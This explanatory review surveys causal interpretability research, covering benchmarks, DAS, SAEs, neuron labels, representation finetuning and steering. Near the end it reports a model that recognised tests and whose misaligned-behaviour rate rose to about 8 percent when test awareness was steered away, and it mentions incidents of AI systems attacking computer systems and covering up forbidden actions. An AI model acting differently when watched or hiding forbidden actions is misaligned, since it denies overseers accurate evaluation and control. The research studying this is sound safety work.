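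Testing each connection with a separate swap is slow, so many methods use gradients to estimate the effects of all the swaps at once. The best method overall, EAP-IG-inputs, averages these estimates over several steps between the two inputs. On the name task, its circuits' distance from the full network was 0.01 to 0.04 for all four models, compared with about 0.7 for random circuits.

Exact swaps were less reliable than these estimates. They scored 0.02 on GPT-2 but 0.49 on Qwen-2.5. In a network trained to have a known circuit, as in InterpBench, they did worse than chance at identifying the circuit's connections. Mueller and colleagues suggest this is because the method is so slow that they had to use fewer examples, and because testing connections one at a time can miss how they work together.

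A good circuit score shows which connections are enough to produce the behavior, but not what information they carry, so many algorithms could fit the same circuit.

### MIB: finding the variables of an algorithm

The second track requires a hypothesized algorithm from the start. For example, a multiple-choice question might describe a box as brown and list gray, black, white and brown as answers A to D. The hypothesis is that the model first finds the position of the right answer, here the fourth, and then retrieves the letter at that position.

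Suppose the source question labels its answers W to Z and the second is correct. Copying the position should make the model answer "B", the second letter in the base question, while copying the letter should make it answer "X". Position is an intermediate result of the proposed algorithm, whereas the quality of the food and the country of a city are facts about the world, so this track comes closest of these benchmarks to the original aim of causal abstraction.

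In the addition task, the variable is whether the ones digits produce a carry. The track also includes a version of RAVEL. The score for these tasks is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).

Mueller and colleagues compared DAS with methods that select neurons, principal components or features from published SAEs. The table shows the average IIA over all layers, with the best layer's score in parentheses. ARC is a set of school science questions, and this track uses the easier ones.

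| Variable | Gemma-2 2B: DAS | Neurons | SAE | Llama-3.1 8B: DAS | Neurons | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple questions: letter | 95 (97) | 84 (99) | 73 (90) | 94 (100) | 86 (100) | 80 (99) |
| Simple questions: position | 77 (93) | 63 (84) | 51 (65) | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 58 (65) |
| ARC: letter | 88 (94) | 82 (99) | 70 (89) | 88 (99) | 85 (100) | 74 (94) |
| ARC: position | 76 (88) | 63 (80) | 54 (70) | 74 (84) | 69 (82) | 55 (67) |
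| Addition: carry | 31 (35) | 33 (43) | 32 (44) | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 38 (55) |
| City: continent | 75 (85) | 66 (71) | 64 (72) | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 64 (72) |
| City: country | 57 (67) | 53 (65) | 49 (56) | 58 (64) | 53 (59) | 50 (57) |
| City: language | 62 (70) | 54 (58) | 53 (59) | 63 (70) | 58 (64) | 55 (57) |

DAS had the highest average everywhere except for the carry in Gemma, where every method was close to chance. SAE features averaged lower than neurons in all 16 comparisons. Qwen-2.5, a much smaller model, was tested only on the simple questions. DAS had its largest lead there, scoring 86 percent for the letter compared with 46 percent for neurons. For GPT-2 on the name task, the score is an error in the size of the model's preference, so lower is better. DAS and neurons were nearly tied for the position of the repeated name (2.20 and 2.22), but DAS did better for the name itself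 (2.08 and 2.35).

The best-layer scores for the letter are not very informative. Even swapping the whole vector scored 100 percent for both models, because by some layer the vector at the last token contains the chosen answer and little else that matters. Position is a harder test, since the method has to change the position without copying the source's letter.

Averaging scores across layers can penalize a faithful method. A model has to compute the position of the answer before it can store it, so the earliest layers may not contain that position. A faithful method should fail in those layers, which lowers its average.

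The result for SAEs is also limited. Features from these particular SAEs were worse than neurons at isolating variables that researchers had already named. MIB doesn't test whether SAEs can discover concepts that nobody has named, which is a common use for them. On AxBench, a benchmark for steering models, SAEs also did worse than simple methods.

These scores were starting points for the leaderboard, and later methods have improved on some of them. In the MIB-based BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task, non-linear versions of DAS did better than ordinary DAS at finding where Llama represents a city's country. In 2026, a slightly more flexible map reliably changed the carry, but this was the spurious alignment that worked just as well for nonsense rules. Also in 2026, Chang and colleagues came within 3.5 points of a full DAS search on the simple multiple-choice questions without learning any rotations.

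### Do these tests favor methods trained on interventions?

DAS is trained to make swaps produce the predicted output, and three of the four benchmarks score it by the effects of swaps. Mueller and colleagues say its success is "not surprising" for this reason, and treat its score as a target for methods that learn without a hypothesis. Methods trained on swaps also took the top places on new entities in RAVEL. In MIB's circuit track, a gradient method had a distance of 0.03 on GPT-2's name task when it used swaps to find the circuit, and 0.29 when it used average activations. The researchers expected this because using swaps is closer to the final test.

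One defense of these tests is that they measure what an explanation should get right. If a probe finds a direction for grammatical number but changing it doesn't affect the verb, the probe hasn't found what the model uses, and it would be strange to call the test unfair. Arora and colleagues take this view, and recommend testing a probe's direction with interventions even though the probe wasn't trained on them. This justifies scoring every method with swaps, but it doesn't show that the method with the highest score has found the model's own variable. Sutter and colleagues argue that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary for a faithful explanation but not sufficient.

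The benchmarks also test on new inputs, which rules out simple memorization but not spurious subspaces. For example, the spurious subspace that let a sentence's topic control Llama's judgment of its sentiment also worked on new inputs.

RAVEL gave the two methods different training signals. It used a classifier to select SAE features and swaps to select neurons, so the SAE may have lost because of how its features were selected. MIB used swaps to select both, and neurons still did better. A lack of training on interventions therefore can't explain the SAEs' poor result, though the quality of the published SAEs might.

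DAS and neuron selection are also both trained on swaps, so DAS's lead over neuron selection is better evidence that variables are spread across many neurons than its lead over probes is. But DAS can choose any direction, including those of single neurons, which gives it many more ways to find both real variables and spurious ones. CausalGym includes control tasks designed to measure that risk. MIB's variable track has no such correction, so its ranking shows which method controls the output best. A separate test is needed to show whether the model normally uses the same subspace.

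## Starting from a hypothesis or from the network

MIB's variable track gives participants the algorithm to look for. Outside a benchmark, researchers have to come up with the algorithm themselves, and they disagree about how. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) describe two approaches, which they call top-down and bottom-up. A top-down researcher proposes an algorithm and then tries to align it with the network, as the Stanford group does. A bottom-up researcher isolates the parts of the network that matter for some behavior and then works out what they do. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), automated circuit search and neuron-by-neuron study are all bottom-up.

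Sun and Toneva argue that researchers who start from a hypothesis have no systematic way to think of candidate algorithms, and that those who start from the network must do a lot of manual work to interpret the circuit they find. Neither approach guarantees a unique answer, since several algorithms can fit the same network.

### The case for each approach

Geiger argued for the top-down approach in his 2023 talk at FAR.AI, an AI safety organization. Researchers who start with a hypothesis can use gradient descent to search for the variables, and he said this had "really transformed" the group's work. He thought that probes, visualizations and some attribution methods were "not really gonna identify the mechanisms we're looking for".

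But even an automated search such as HyperDAS needs someone to say what to look for. Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, point out that people can propose an algorithm for two-digit addition because they know how to add, but can't do the same for a network that predicts how proteins fold.

Bottom-up researchers disagree among themselves about which parts to study. Anthropic (2023) argued that the first step is to find the right components, and that neurons are unsuitable because many are polysemantic. One neuron in the image model InceptionV1, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. SAEs are meant to replace such neurons with units that each respond to one thing.

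In October 2026, Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that the field had misread this evidence. Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who helped find some of the early examples, now recommends "rapid normal science on the network itself", with AI agents running many of the experiments. He blames InceptionV1's messy late layers on flaws in its architecture. After ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, he could easily interpret 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the last layer, up from almost none.

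He thinks most neurons that still look mixed began with one job and grew into related ones. For example, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". In the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90 percent of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job, and that 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. He warns that these figures depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as one job.

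*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, describes a mixed reception. Potts thought the post was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems any easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but did not think it changed the overall picture significantly. Cammarata himself said it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

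Other evidence is mixed. Arora, Wu and colleagues, who found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits made of neurons can be as sparse as circuits made of SAE features, included two contributors to the Stanford group's benchmarks, Arora and Wu. But *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that principal components explained the image network AlexNet better than neurons did, on two measures of completeness and in a user study. AlexNet is an old design, so this doesn't refute Cammarata's claim about newer ones.

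Cammarata's argument is mainly against SAEs, and much of it is compatible with the Stanford approach. If each neuron has one job, researchers have better parts to work with, but they still need to find out how the parts combine into an algorithm.

### Testing labels that GPT-4 wrote

In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI used GPT-4 to write short descriptions of about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested whether these descriptions predicted when a neuron fires and whether changing the neuron had the effect that its description implied.

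For the first test, they sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose labels scored highest under OpenAI's own method. For each neuron, they generated sentences containing things the label covered and searched a large body of text for things that made the neuron fire. On average, a neuron fired on 64 percent of the examples its label covered, and the label covered 50 percent of the examples on which the neuron fired. A neuron labeled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another.

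OpenAI's scoring method could easily miss such errors because it used only ten passages, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" but has the label "years 2000 and 2001". The label is wrong about half of what it covers, but this can affect the score only if one of the random passages contains "2001". If "2001" appears in one passage in 10,000, the chance that any of the five contains it is about 0.05 percent.

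The second test used interchange interventions. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with "2024". If a neuron represents the year, replacing its value with the one from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to "2001". Huang and colleagues applied this test to groups of neurons with labels about numbers, verbs, times or places, on tasks such as converting units and naming capitals. They ranked the neurons by their labels' scores and swapped the top few percent, then progressively more.

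On most tasks, neurons chosen by their labels had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random. Labels about numbers did somewhat better. A much simpler method, ranking neurons by how selectively they fired on the relevant words, did far better. In the first layer, swapping the top 20 percent of neurons in this ranking produced 80 percent of the effect of swapping them all. The ranking had the advantage of using activations on the test inputs, but its success shows that the neurons could affect the answers and that the labels had failed to pick out the important ones.

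No single neuron changed the model's behavior in any of the tasks. This is weak evidence against any one label, because hundreds of neurons may contribute to the same function. Still, it is a reason not to treat a labeled neuron as a variable in an algorithm.

Huang and colleagues also doubted that ordinary language was precise enough for explanations. The label "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", for example, leaves it unclear whether the neuron should fire on a question mark. More than 30 percent of the labels contained the phrase "related to". Huang and colleagues suggested writing explanations in a programming language instead, which would bring them closer to the causal models that the group writes for its own hypotheses.

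### How researchers test neuron descriptions now

These numbers describe labels from 2023 for a model from 2019. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, used AI agents to run experiments on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and write the descriptions. They then tested the descriptions in several ways:

- **Detection:** A second model reads the description and predicts whether the neuron will fire in a passage. It is right 95 percent of the time when the alternative is random text.
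- **Simulation:** The researchers turn the neuron off, then replace its strong activations with ones predicted from the description. This repairs 73 percent of the damage that such a replacement could repair.
- **Writing:** A model uses the description to write text that makes the neuron fire. Some of this text produced stronger activations than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The detection score isn't comparable with the 2023 results because random text is easy to rule out, while Huang and colleagues deliberately looked for cases the label might have missed. The simulation test is more demanding, but like causal scrubbing, it checks only whether the model still works, not whether a swap changes the answer as predicted.

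Tigges and colleagues also found that removing the weakest 92 percent of activations in the parts of Qwen they studied raised its prediction error by only 2.9 percent. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on error to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the total number of neurons rose about twentyfold, so there was still more to explain in the largest model. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) asks whether the findings hold for unusual inputs, where researchers most want to anticipate harmful behavior.

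### What month is six months after August?

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), whose senior authors include Geiger, shows how a hypothesis can change during a study. The paper examines how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" Earlier work had found that language models arrange the months in a circle, and that small networks can learn to add by rotating around a circle. The obvious hypothesis was therefore that Llama moves six steps around a circle of twelve months.

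The researchers used distributed alignment search (DAS) to look for three variables: the starting month, the number of months to add, and the answer. All three searches pointed to the feed-forward network (MLP) in layer 18, at the last token, as the place where Llama combines the two inputs. Just before this MLP, swaps of the inputs worked more than 95 percent of the time. Just after it, accuracy for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, while swaps of the answer became almost perfect. The pattern was similar for weekdays, hours and ordinary addition. But the circle of months didn't appear at that token until layers 22 to 25.

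This suggested that Llama might instead compute 6 + 8 = 14, since August is the eighth month, and only later convert 14 into February. The near-perfect swaps of the answer couldn't distinguish the two hypotheses, because Llama would say "February" whether the swapped subspace held 14 or "February". With only that evidence, the researchers could have given the variable the wrong name.

To tell the hypotheses apart, they copied activations between months questions and addition problems. One month after February and six months after September are both March, but the sums are 3 and 15. Copying activations from either question into an addition problem should give the same number if Llama stores the month, and different numbers if it stores the sum. The numbers differed, and Llama gave the predicted sum more than 60 percent of the time, counting answers that were 100 too high, such as 114 instead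 of 14. In the other direction, copying the result of "6+8=" into a months question made Llama answer "February". These swaps worked at least 40 percent of the time for months, weekdays and hours, and for months they worked about as often as Llama normally answers correctly.

The swaps also located the cause of many mistakes. When Llama answered a question such as "twenty months after October" incorrectly, in 63 percent of the tests it had still computed the right sum (here, 30) but failed to convert it into a month.

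Feucht and colleagues next used the subspace from DAS to look for the neurons that write the sum. They found 28, about 0.2 percent of the neurons in that layer's MLP. Turning them off reduced accuracy on addition from 95 to 24 percent, while turning off all the others in the MLP reduced it only to 86 percent. The 28 neurons form groups that repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 numbers. For example, a group with a period of 10 tracks the last digit of the sum, and one with a period of 2 tracks whether the sum is odd or even.

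One neuron responds in the same way to seven hours after 06:00, seven months after June and seventeen hours after 16:00. The sums are 13, 13 and 33, which all end in 3, but someone who looked only at the texts might call the neuron polysemantic. The hypothesis made it possible to interpret this neuron, and studying the neurons showed how Llama carries out the hypothesized step.

The study is more convincing than a high DAS score alone. If DAS had merely exploited a subspace to change months, that subspace would be unlikely to produce the right number in an addition problem. Steering the repeating patterns directly is weaker evidence, because the researchers had to make them ten times their natural size. The study covers only one model and only questions that count forward, and it doesn't explain how Llama converts 14 into February.

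It may also explain why researchers using rotations failed to find the carry in Llama's two-digit addition. Patterns that repeat every 10 and every 100 numbers can give the digits of a sum without a separate step for carrying. If Llama adds this way, the researchers were looking for a variable that the model doesn't have. They couldn't tell from a failed search whether the carry was absent or what the model might be using instead.

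### Combining partial hypotheses

Some hypotheses are right for only some inputs. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) therefore let the high-level model depend on the input. They trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10 and tested at every layer whether the network had stored each number separately, the sum of two of them, or the total.

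They could find X, Y and Z separately up to layer 4, but only the total at layer 11. In the layers between, each partial sum matched only some of the swaps. X + Y did better than the other pairs, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and can combine X and Y before it reaches Z. The total matched perfectly at every layer, but this is not evidence about the order of the steps, because they swapped a subspace large enough to carry everything the answer depends on.

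Their solution assigns each input to whichever causal model describes it best, or to a model with no intermediate variables. Suppose "X + Y first" works for 70 of 100 inputs. Applying it to all 100 covers every input but makes many errors. Applying it only to the 70 is accurate but leaves 30 inputs unexplained. If "Y + Z first" works for 20 of those 30, the combination explains 90. Pîslar and colleagues call the number of explained inputs the strength of a hypothesis and measure its faithfulness by interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). At every level of faithfulness, the combined models were stronger than the single ones.

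The method can only combine models that someone has already written. As with sorting inputs into buckets, the resulting combination also needs testing on inputs that weren't used to choose it.

### Learning the high-level model from the network

Saulus and colleagues try to work without a hypothesis. They assume that many low-level variables act in groups, so that a few hidden factors can summarize how they affect one another. If each of 100 neurons affects each of 100 others, a causal graph needs 10,000 arrows to show this directly, but 200 if the effects pass through one factor between the groups.

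More generally, let A be a table with a 1 wherever variable i affects variable j. The method looks for two smaller tables, Q and R, such that:

A_ij = 1 exactly when some factor k has Q_ik = 1 and R_jk = 1

Q records which variables feed into each factor, and R records which variables each factor affects. Saulus and colleagues prove that the factors form a causal abstraction of the original system. The relation is weaker than constructive abstraction because one neuron can belong to several factors. To make the answer unique apart from relabeling, they also assume that every factor has anchors, meaning at least one variable that feeds only that factor and at least one that only that factor affects.

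Real networks may not meet these assumptions. In a fully connected layer, every neuron affects every neuron in the next, so a single factor could summarize the whole layer without explaining anything. The method is useful only if it can ignore unimportant connections. It also does not label the factors it produces. Saulus and colleagues could check the factors in simulations where they knew the right answer, but for a network that does arithmetic they had to interpret the learned factors themselves.

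A discovered unit can be real but hard to name, because an SAE may split one concept among several features. The result from Zaghw and colleagues suggests intervening on those features together.

### Comparing networks without stating the algorithm

Sun and Toneva ask an easier question: do two networks use the same algorithm, whatever it is? Their test has three steps:

1. Make variants of each network by changing parts that don't affect the task. The variants should still use the same algorithm.
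2. Compare the activations of one variant with those of another variant of the same network, and with those of a variant of the other network. Two sets of activations are similar if a linear map can turn one into the other.
3. Repeat this many times, starting from each network in turn.

If the networks share an algorithm, a variant should be closer to its own relative only about half the time, and the score is near 1. If a variant is always closer to its own relative, the score is 0.

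Sun and Toneva first tried this on transformers that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for the task, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. Networks with the same algorithm scored high. Different sorting algorithms had an average score of 0.43 with each other, but only 0.01 with the counting algorithms, so the test also detected the broader similarity among sorting algorithms.

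They then used the task of naming the person mentioned only once, for which earlier studies had found one circuit in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models. The average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. These scores agree with the earlier studies, but models in the same family also have similar designs and training data, which could themselves make the activations alike, so the experiment with known algorithms is better evidence.

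Sun and Toneva hope the test will let researchers study a small network in place of a large one. On this task, for example, researchers could interpret Pythia-160M and apply the result to Pythia-2.8B, which is more than 17 times as large. They would still have to work out the small network's algorithm, and to make the variants they would need to know which parts of both networks matter for the task.

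## Using causal findings to predict and change behaviour

After finding the subspace that carries a variable, a researcher can edit it to change the model's behaviour or check it to predict when the model will make a mistake. Members of the Stanford group have tried both since 2024. Some of their most effective edits use a learned subspace without any hypothesis about what it represents.

### Representation finetuning

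People usually adapt a language model to a task by finetuning it, which means training it further on examples of the task. Updating every weight of a large model takes a lot of compute. A popular alternative, LoRA, keeps the original weights and learns small corrections to add to them. In *ReFT* (2024), Wu and colleagues leave the weights unchanged and learn an edit to the activations.

Their main version, LoReFT, comes from the subspace swap in distributed alignment search (DAS), which replaces the base's coordinates with those of a source input:

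h_b + Rᵀ(R h_s − R h_b)

LoReFT has no source input. It calculates the new coordinates from the activations that it is editing:

h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

Here h is the activation vector for one token at one layer. R and Rᵀ work as they do in DAS, for a subspace with r dimensions. Wh + b takes the place of the source's coordinates and gives the values that h should have in the subspace. W is a matrix the same size as R, and b is a list of r numbers.

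Training adjusts R, W and b until the model gives the right answers, while the model's own weights stay fixed. The researcher chooses the layers, the value of r, and how many tokens to edit at the start and end of the prompt.

Such an edit can change what the rotated "p and q" network computes. In that network, R is (0.94, 0.34) and Rh equals p. If W is zero and b is 1, the edit sets p to true on every input, so the network computes q instead of "p and q". For (false, true), the edit moves the neurons from (−0.34, 0.94) to (0.60, 1.28), and the output becomes "true". With a nonzero W, the new value of Rh could also depend on the input.

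The table compares LoReFT with LoRA on models from 2019 to 2024. The figures in brackets are trained parameters as a share of the model's size.

| Model | Test | LoRA | LoReFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | common sense | 74.7% (0.826%) | 80.2% (0.031%) |
| Llama-3 8B | common sense | 80.8% (0.700%) | 86.6% (0.026%) |
| LLaMA-7B | arithmetic | 46.9% (0.826%) | 42.6% (0.031%) |
| LLaMA-13B | arithmetic | 51.1% (0.670%) | 49.6% (0.025%) |
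| Llama-2 7B | following instructions | 81.5% (0.125%) | 85.6% (0.004%) |
| RoBERTa-large | GLUE language tests | 88.1% (0.225%) | 88.2% (0.014%) |

For LLaMA-7B, LoReFT trained about 2 million parameters and LoRA more than 50 million. The LoRA figures come from earlier studies. DoRA, a refined version of LoRA, came closer to LoReFT, scoring 78.1 percent on the first test. LoReFT did worse at arithmetic, where the models wrote out their reasoning before answering. Wu and colleagues suggest that an edit to the prompt has less effect as the answer gets longer.

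Researchers still use the method. *HEFT* (2025) lists extensions for combining several skills and for training across separate devices, and *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) treats LoReFT with r = 4 as a competitive baseline.

Wu and colleagues don't know why LoReFT works, but they suggest that it may create new causal pathways or change the strength of existing ones. They also see its success as a serious challenge to research that interprets neurons one at a time, since a subspace spread across many neurons can control the model's behaviour on so many tasks. But this doesn't follow, because DAS fits R to a hypothesis about the network, while LoReFT can use any subspace that improves the answers, including one that the model doesn't normally use for the task.

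### Predicting mistakes on unfamiliar inputs

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, asked whether a known causal variable can show which of a model's answers are wrong. They tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks, with high-level models from earlier research:

- **Names:** give the name that a sentence mentions only once. The variable is the position of the repeated name.
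- **Prices:** decide whether a price lies within a range. The variables are the checks against the two bounds.
- **Cities:** name a city's country. The variable is the country.
- **Exam:** answer multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test that covers 57 subjects. The variable is the position of the chosen answer.
- **Harry Potter:** pretend not to know the books when asked where a passage comes from. The variable is whether to refuse.

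The main method, counterfactual simulation, uses interchange interventions to predict whether a model's answer is correct. Suppose the model answers "Peru" for some city. We copy the values in the country subspace from that run into several runs on other cities that the model got right. If these runs now produce "Peru", the model probably found its answer in the usual way. If they produce something else, the method predicts a mistake. The method needs no examples of wrong answers, but each prediction takes several extra runs.

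The second method, value probing, trains a linear classifier to read the variable's value from the subspace. If the classifier doesn't assign high confidence to any value, the method predicts that the network will make a mistake.

Huang and colleagues compared these methods with two kinds of baseline. The first measured the model's confidence by the probabilities it gave to the words of its answer. The second used a probe trained to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, based on activations from the last token of the prompt or from locations outside the causal variable.

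They then changed the prompts in ways that shouldn't affect how to solve the task. The table shows five of the ten changes. Each score is the probability that a method ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. The confidence column gives the best of four versions.

| Change to the prompt | Model's accuracy | Confidence | Probe at last token | Counterfactual simulation |
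|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices: £ instead of $ | 96 → 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Names: written in Chinese | 98 → 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Cities: both examples from one country | 90 → 78% | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Exam: extra option, "The correct answer is A" | 65 → 55% | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Harry Potter: reworded question | 97 → 92% | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation scored highest on eight of the ten changes, and its average score was about 14 percent higher than earlier methods' average. Its lead on the reworded Harry Potter question was small compared with the variation between runs. Value probing was less reliable and scored only 0.603 for cities, even on familiar prompts.

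Scores on familiar prompts were a poor guide to scores on changed prompts. On the price task, the last-token probe scored 0.955 on familiar prompts, above counterfactual simulation's 0.907, but fell to 0.627 when the currency changed.

Another comparison gives clearer evidence that the causal location matters. Training the same kind of probe on the causal variable instead of the last token raised its score from 0.607 to 0.806 for Chinese names and from 0.808 to 0.910 for cities with a Japanese template. The scores for the exam and Harry Potter hardly changed because the variable was already at the last token.

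Subspaces with a higher interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) generally predicted mistakes better, until IIA approached 100 percent. Some in early layers had a high IIA but predicted mistakes poorly, probably because the model computes the variable there whether or not it answers correctly. Huang and colleagues suggest that if two alignments have similar IIA, researchers might prefer the one that predicts mistakes better. This is a useful extra test because DAS doesn't train subspaces to predict mistakes. They didn't check whether the test also detects parasite features, which can change an answer even if the model doesn't normally use them.

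The method has practical limits. It requires a high-level model, and for the exam the researchers knew only how the network handles multiple-choice questions, not how it solves the problems. The tests also used equal numbers of right and wrong answers. If only 9 answers in 100 are wrong, as with prices in pounds, a method scoring 0.856 would still raise many false alarms.

### AxBench: detecting and steering concepts

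In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared methods for detecting a concept in a text and for steering a model to write about it. They sampled 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, from the labels of sparse autoencoder (SAE) features in two of Google's Gemma-2 models. For each concept, they used GPT-4o mini to help produce 144 training examples, half with the concept and half without.

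In the steering test, the model responds to an ordinary instruction while the method steers it towards the concept. Another language model gives the response three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single 0 gives 0. This penalises methods that add the concept but make the model ignore the instruction, as strong steering often does.

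| Method | Detection (0.5 is chance) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | – | 0.741 |
| Full finetuning (smaller model, 20 concepts) | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen by how well it detects | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

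Difference-in-means takes the average activation when the concept is present, subtracts the average when it is absent, and uses the result as a direction. ReFT-r1, which the study introduced, learns one direction for both detection and steering. These two methods and the probe detected concepts best, with no significant difference between them.

Prompting ranked first for steering, and finetuning ranked second. Prompting led because of its results on the larger model, where it scored 1.07 and LoReFT scored 0.77. Prompting and LoReFT scored almost the same on the smaller model.

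A direction that detected a concept well didn't necessarily steer the model well. The probe was one of the best detectors but steered worse than the SAE features. Choosing SAE features by how well they detect a concept greatly improved their detection score but slightly lowered their steering score.

Wu and colleagues attribute part of the SAEs' poor performance to their automatic labels, which often describe particular words rather than broader ideas. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) instead used supervision to select and label the features, and SAEs came close to LoRA's reference score on AxBench. That is a large improvement, although LoRA had scored well below prompting.

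The group also improved its own methods. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced RePS, which trains edits both to introduce a concept and to suppress it. On Gemma models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, RePS substantially narrowed the gap with prompting. It also kept suppressing concepts when users tried prompts that got around ordinary instructions. *HyperSteer* (2025) trains a second network to produce the steering vector from a description of the desired change.

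### What a successful edit shows

An edit can change a model's behavior without revealing how the model works. Prompting got the best steering score in AxBench, but a prompt doesn't explain the model's internal algorithm. LoReFT looks more like an explanation because it edits a subspace and comes from DAS, but its score is evidence only that its edits change behavior.

The second claim requires a hypothesis about what the subspace represents, swaps that could prove the hypothesis wrong, and evidence that the model relies on the subspace when it runs without edits. Counterfactual simulation provides some of this evidence, because it uses the subspace to predict which of the model's unedited answers are correct. A correct explanation may still be a poor tool for control. For example, if a model stores a variable in several places, editing one of them may change very little.

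The difference mattered when Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. The rate of misaligned behavior in Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to zero, but the model had also become better at recognizing tests. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that when researchers subtracted a steering vector for test awareness, the rate rose to about 8 percent. The edit changed the model's behavior. To conclude that Claude had behaved well because it recognized the tests, we also need evidence that the vector represents this recognition and that subtracting it doesn't make the model behave worse for some other reason.

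### New priorities at Google DeepMind and Anthropic

In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had changed direction over the past year, and cited the Claude case as an example of the new approach. The team had hoped to reverse-engineer networks completely, but its members now think even nearly complete reverse-engineering is "far out of reach". They can't rule out success with more time and don't want other researchers to stop trying. They prefer to work on problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and to measure progress on concrete tasks. They recommend starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, steering and probing.

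Their own experience with SAEs was one reason. For much of 2024 they improved technical measures, such as how accurately an SAE reproduces activations, without learning how useful those improvements were. They had also expected classifiers built from a few SAE features to work better on unfamiliar inputs, but mostly they didn't. This is compatible with Huang and colleagues' results, because an SAE feature can be easy to interpret even if the model doesn't use it for the task.

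Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change on December 3, 2026. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes the team's historical aim as "fully understanding the mechanisms of neural network models". Over the past year, the team has moved towards work that could help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards studying model cognition at other levels of abstraction.

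One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only the text may miss problems. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Another reason is that people need to investigate incidents in which AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

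These investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, so an edit that only prevents the behaviour isn't enough. The team still needs to explain particular incidents correctly, but not whole models.

Some researchers defend the more ambitious aim. One commenter on the DeepMind post argued that nobody can plan the most important breakthroughs around their expected uses, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. Another replied that most progress comes from small improvements. The ambitious approach also attracts commercial interest. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* (2026) reports that OpenAI discussed an acquisition or partnership with Goodfire, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

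*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects more specifically that if interpretability has to compete with methods that never look inside a model, researchers will keep whatever scores well, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model. AxBench's steering test has this problem because explanations don't count toward the score. But the objection depends on the task. When Huang and colleagues tested predictions on unfamiliar inputs, methods that used the model's causal variables had an advantage, so that kind of test can reward understanding.
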